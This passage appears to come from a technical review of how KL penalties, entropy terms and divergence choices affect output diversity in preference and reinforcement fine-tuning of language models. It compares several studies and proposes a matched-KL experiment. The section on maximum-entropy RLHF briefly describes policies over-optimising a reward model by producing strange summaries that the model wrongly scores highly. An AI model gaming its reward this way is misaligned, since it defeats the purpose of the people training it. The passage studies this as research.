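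Their calibration experiment used multiple-choice questions. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer 80% probability. DPO made the model less calibrated than it was at the start, but raising τ made it better calibrated than at the start, with similar accuracy. Because a choice among four letters has at most 1.39 nats of entropy, this result is weak evidence about the diversity of long responses. Across these experiments, the team measured cross-entropy with the reference but did not report entropy or KL, and without one of those we can't calculate how much entropy the policy lost.

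Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same objective mostly in the opposite direction. They argue that reverse KL is sometimes not selective enough: if the reference has two peaks and the policy can represent only one, minimising reverse KL can produce a broad peak that covers both, along with the improbable region between them. Setting τ below 1 concentrates the policy on one peak. When all rewards are equal, the target is the tempered distribution with α = 1/τ, which has the lowest KL of any policy with the same entropy.

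They trained a version of Mistral-7B similar to the one in the mathematics experiment above, with τ from 0.8 to 1.2. Compared with ordinary DPO, entropy was 26% lower at τ = 0.8 and 30% higher at τ = 1.2. In Example B, the exact target at τ = 0.8 would have 14 nats of entropy instead of 101.6, a loss of 86%, at a KL of 6.8 nats. Real text differs from Example B, but the comparison again suggests that a moderate change to the objective can have a milder effect in training than at the optimum.

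Lower entropy came with slightly better scores. At τ = 0.9, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 26.4% to 28.8%, although results varied by about two points across three training runs. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the best result was 30.7% at τ = 0.95, compared with 28.8% for ordinary DPO. With repeated sampling, τ below 1 also did better on GSM8K, but τ = 1.1 did better on HumanEval after more than 100 attempts.

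The GSM8K and soft preference learning experiments used different problems and sampling temperatures, so their seemingly opposite results are not directly comparable. Omura and colleagues used the whole benchmark and tried many temperatures, and ordinary DPO usually did best at about 0.5. Slocum and colleagues found their method's advantage on hard problems and sampled at temperatures of 1 or more. A model trained to have low entropy can also recover some variety at a higher sampling temperature. On a multiple-choice benchmark, Omura and colleagues found that models with a lower τ had more entropy at the same accuracy once the temperature was allowed to vary. Measuring entropy at one temperature therefore doesn't fully show how much variety a user can get from a model.

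### An entropy bonus without a reference

A developer could drop the reference model if the entropy term alone produced the penalty's benefits. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested this in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* by training Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise online posts. The training objective added an entropy bonus, divided by the length of the summary, to a reward model's score. GPT-4o-mini then judged the models' summaries against human-written ones.

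At a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, the smaller model over-optimised the reward at every entropy coefficient tested. A learning rate ten times lower gave reasonable results, but so did training with no entropy bonus, which won about 50% of comparisons, up from 30–35% before reinforcement learning. The larger model never beat its starting point with an entropy bonus, even at a learning rate 20 times lower than the one that worked with a KL penalty.

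Entropy rose in the failed runs and fell gradually in the successful ones. Without the cross-entropy term, the optimal policy is proportional to e^(R(y)/c), where c is the entropy coefficient, and doesn't depend on the reference's probabilities. A policy can therefore increase its entropy by spreading probability over many strange summaries that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The cross-entropy term discourages this because those summaries are improbable under the reference. This protects quality, even though the term also lets the policy collapse onto a probable output with little KL penalty.

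Çağatan and Akgün recorded both KL and the entropy bonus. In their runs without a KL penalty, the two models ended at almost the same KL, but only the larger one collapsed into over-optimisation. Penalising entropy instead of rewarding it prevented over-optimisation in the smaller model at the higher learning rate but was unstable in the larger one. Neither KL nor entropy alone predicted whether training would succeed.

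### The choice of divergence

*The Choice of Divergence* tests DPH-RL, a method that replaces reverse KL with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence. The experiments used Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and database queries. GRPO without a KL penalty, DAPO and training with reverse KL all lowered pass@k relative to the base model. Models trained in these ways answered only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training. Reverse KL did even worse on tasks unlike the training data. DPH-RL improved both pass@1 and pass@k over GRPO and largely avoided the loss on those tasks.

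However, the method changes more than the divergence. Before training, it samples several answers to each problem from the starting model and uses them to split the problems into two sets. Training then applies only the divergence to problems the model nearly always solves and only the reward to harder ones. Training with an ordinary penalty applies both terms to every problem, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of switching from reverse to forward KL.

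The forward-KL version also amounts to supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers. It stores one response for each nearly solved problem and minimises log p(y) − log q(y) for it. Since p is fixed, the loss is lowest when the policy always gives the stored response. Whether the policy keeps its variety then depends on the stored responses differing across problems and on the policy not memorising each one. The Jensen–Shannon version's loss for a stored response is instead lowest when q(y) = p(y), so it pulls the response back to its original probability and doesn't reward memorising it.

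This resembles ARMOR, which also stabilised training by adding correct responses from the reference. In both, the reference supplies samples that the policy might no longer produce. A penalty estimated only from the policy's own samples can't do that, whichever divergence it is meant to estimate. The benefit may therefore come more from training on the reference's responses than from any property of forward KL.

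The October 2026 paper *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* argues that neither direction of KL prevents collapse onto one solution strategy. The argument applies to the usual objective, which combines a reward and a KL penalty on every problem, and it requires a small penalty coefficient β. Under forward KL, if one strategy earns at least Δ more reward than any other, the target distribution gives all the others a combined probability of at most β/Δ. For Δ = 0.1, this limit is 1% at β = 0.001 and 10% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1 it reaches 100%, so it no longer implies collapse.

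Reverse KL depends on β in a similar way. The same lead multiplies the odds of the better strategy by about 22,000 at β = 0.01 but by only 2.7 at β = 0.1. Both directions of KL therefore allow collapse at the coefficients common in reasoning work and resist it when β is comparable with the difference in reward. This argument doesn't apply directly to DPH-RL, because it removes the reward from the problems where it applies the divergence. The argument also doesn't explain collapse between strategies that earn equal rewards, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' "1 or 2" experiment.

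### Why the results disagree

The studies share the word "diversity" but differ in almost everything else:

| Study | Reference | What varied | Reward | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (ARMOR) | Best checkpoint of an earlier run | β from 0.001 to 1 | Correctness and length | Accuracy, KL in both directions |
| Liu and colleagues | Distilled reasoning model, with resets | β of 0 and 0.0001 | Several automatic checks | Accuracy, KL, entropy |
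| *Benefits and Pitfalls* | Small transformer trained on paths | β | Correctness | Accuracy, distinct correct paths |
| Slocum and colleagues | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | τ from 1 to 11 | Preferences | Quality, semantic diversity, repeated attempts |
| Omura and colleagues | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | τ from 0.8 to 1.2 | Preferences | Accuracy, entropy, pass@k |
| Çağatan and Akgün | Fine-tuned Pythia | Entropy coefficient | Reward model | Judged quality, KL, entropy bonus |
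| *The Choice of Divergence* | Starting model | Type of divergence | Correctness | Pass@1, pass@k |

The choice of reference determines what the penalty can preserve. In the planning experiments, the reference had been trained on several paths for each pair, so staying close to it kept several paths available. ARMOR's reference had already been through 140 steps of reinforcement learning, and a penalty could not recover any variety those steps had removed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, a strong penalty likewise preserved high diversity only on the task with a broad reference.

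The same value of β can have different effects. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For a right-or-wrong reward, this is equivalent to multiplying β by that standard deviation, if we ignore sampling noise and limits on the size of updates. On a problem with a 50% success rate, β = 0.001 acts like 0.0005. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, it acts like about 0.0001. In preference training, the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward model, and in DPO it depends on how consistently people preferred one response to another.

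The best way to preserve diversity also depends on the type of reward. With preference rewards, the target itself can be narrow, and a larger τ corrects that directly. When the reward is for correctness alone, diversity among correct answers falls for other reasons, and keeping old answers in the training data is a more direct remedy.

Finally, the measures respond to different changes. Pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct answers. Counting distinct paths does, but it doesn't measure how evenly the policy uses them. Entropy per token can rise because the text has become incoherent, as it did in the failed Pythia runs. The studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a penalty preserves diversity even if they had trained the same model.

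### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measures how much entropy a policy loses at a fixed reverse KL from a fixed reference. Comparing runs with the same β or the same number of steps can't answer this, because those runs can reach different KLs. Liu et al. and Çağatan and Akgün recorded measures of both entropy and KL, but they didn't compare training methods at matched KL.

A direct test would start every run from the same reference and save checkpoints as the policy moves away. It would include ordinary training at several values of β, training with no penalty, and supervised fine-tuning. Best-of-n sampling would be a useful comparison because its KL has a known upper bound. In some runs, the program could adjust β to hold the policy at a chosen divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The researchers could then compare the policies at divergences of, say, 1, 3, 10 and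 30 nats per response.

At each checkpoint, experimenters would estimate both entropies, the cross-entropy and the KL from sampled responses, as described earlier. In Example B, the standard deviation of a response's surprise is about 27 nats, so 400 samples would estimate the reference's entropy with a standard error of about 1.4 nats. This is precise enough to be useful because the largest possible entropy loss at a KL of 1 nat is 37 nats. Real responses vary in length and may need more samples.

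The experiment should use at least two kinds of prompt. Short open-ended requests would test whether the policy collapses onto a single reply, and problems with several known solution methods would test whether it drops some of those methods. Researchers would need to report KL and entropy for each prompt as well as on average. Running the same prompts with a right-or-wrong reward and with a learned reward model would show whether small differences in reward increase the entropy loss at equal KL.

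Researchers could also compare each training method's curve with the theoretical limit, which is the greatest entropy loss possible at each KL. For a small artificial reference, they can calculate this limit exactly from the tempered distributions. The limit is harder to calculate for a large language model, but the curves would still show whether ordinary training removes one or ten nats of entropy per nat of KL.
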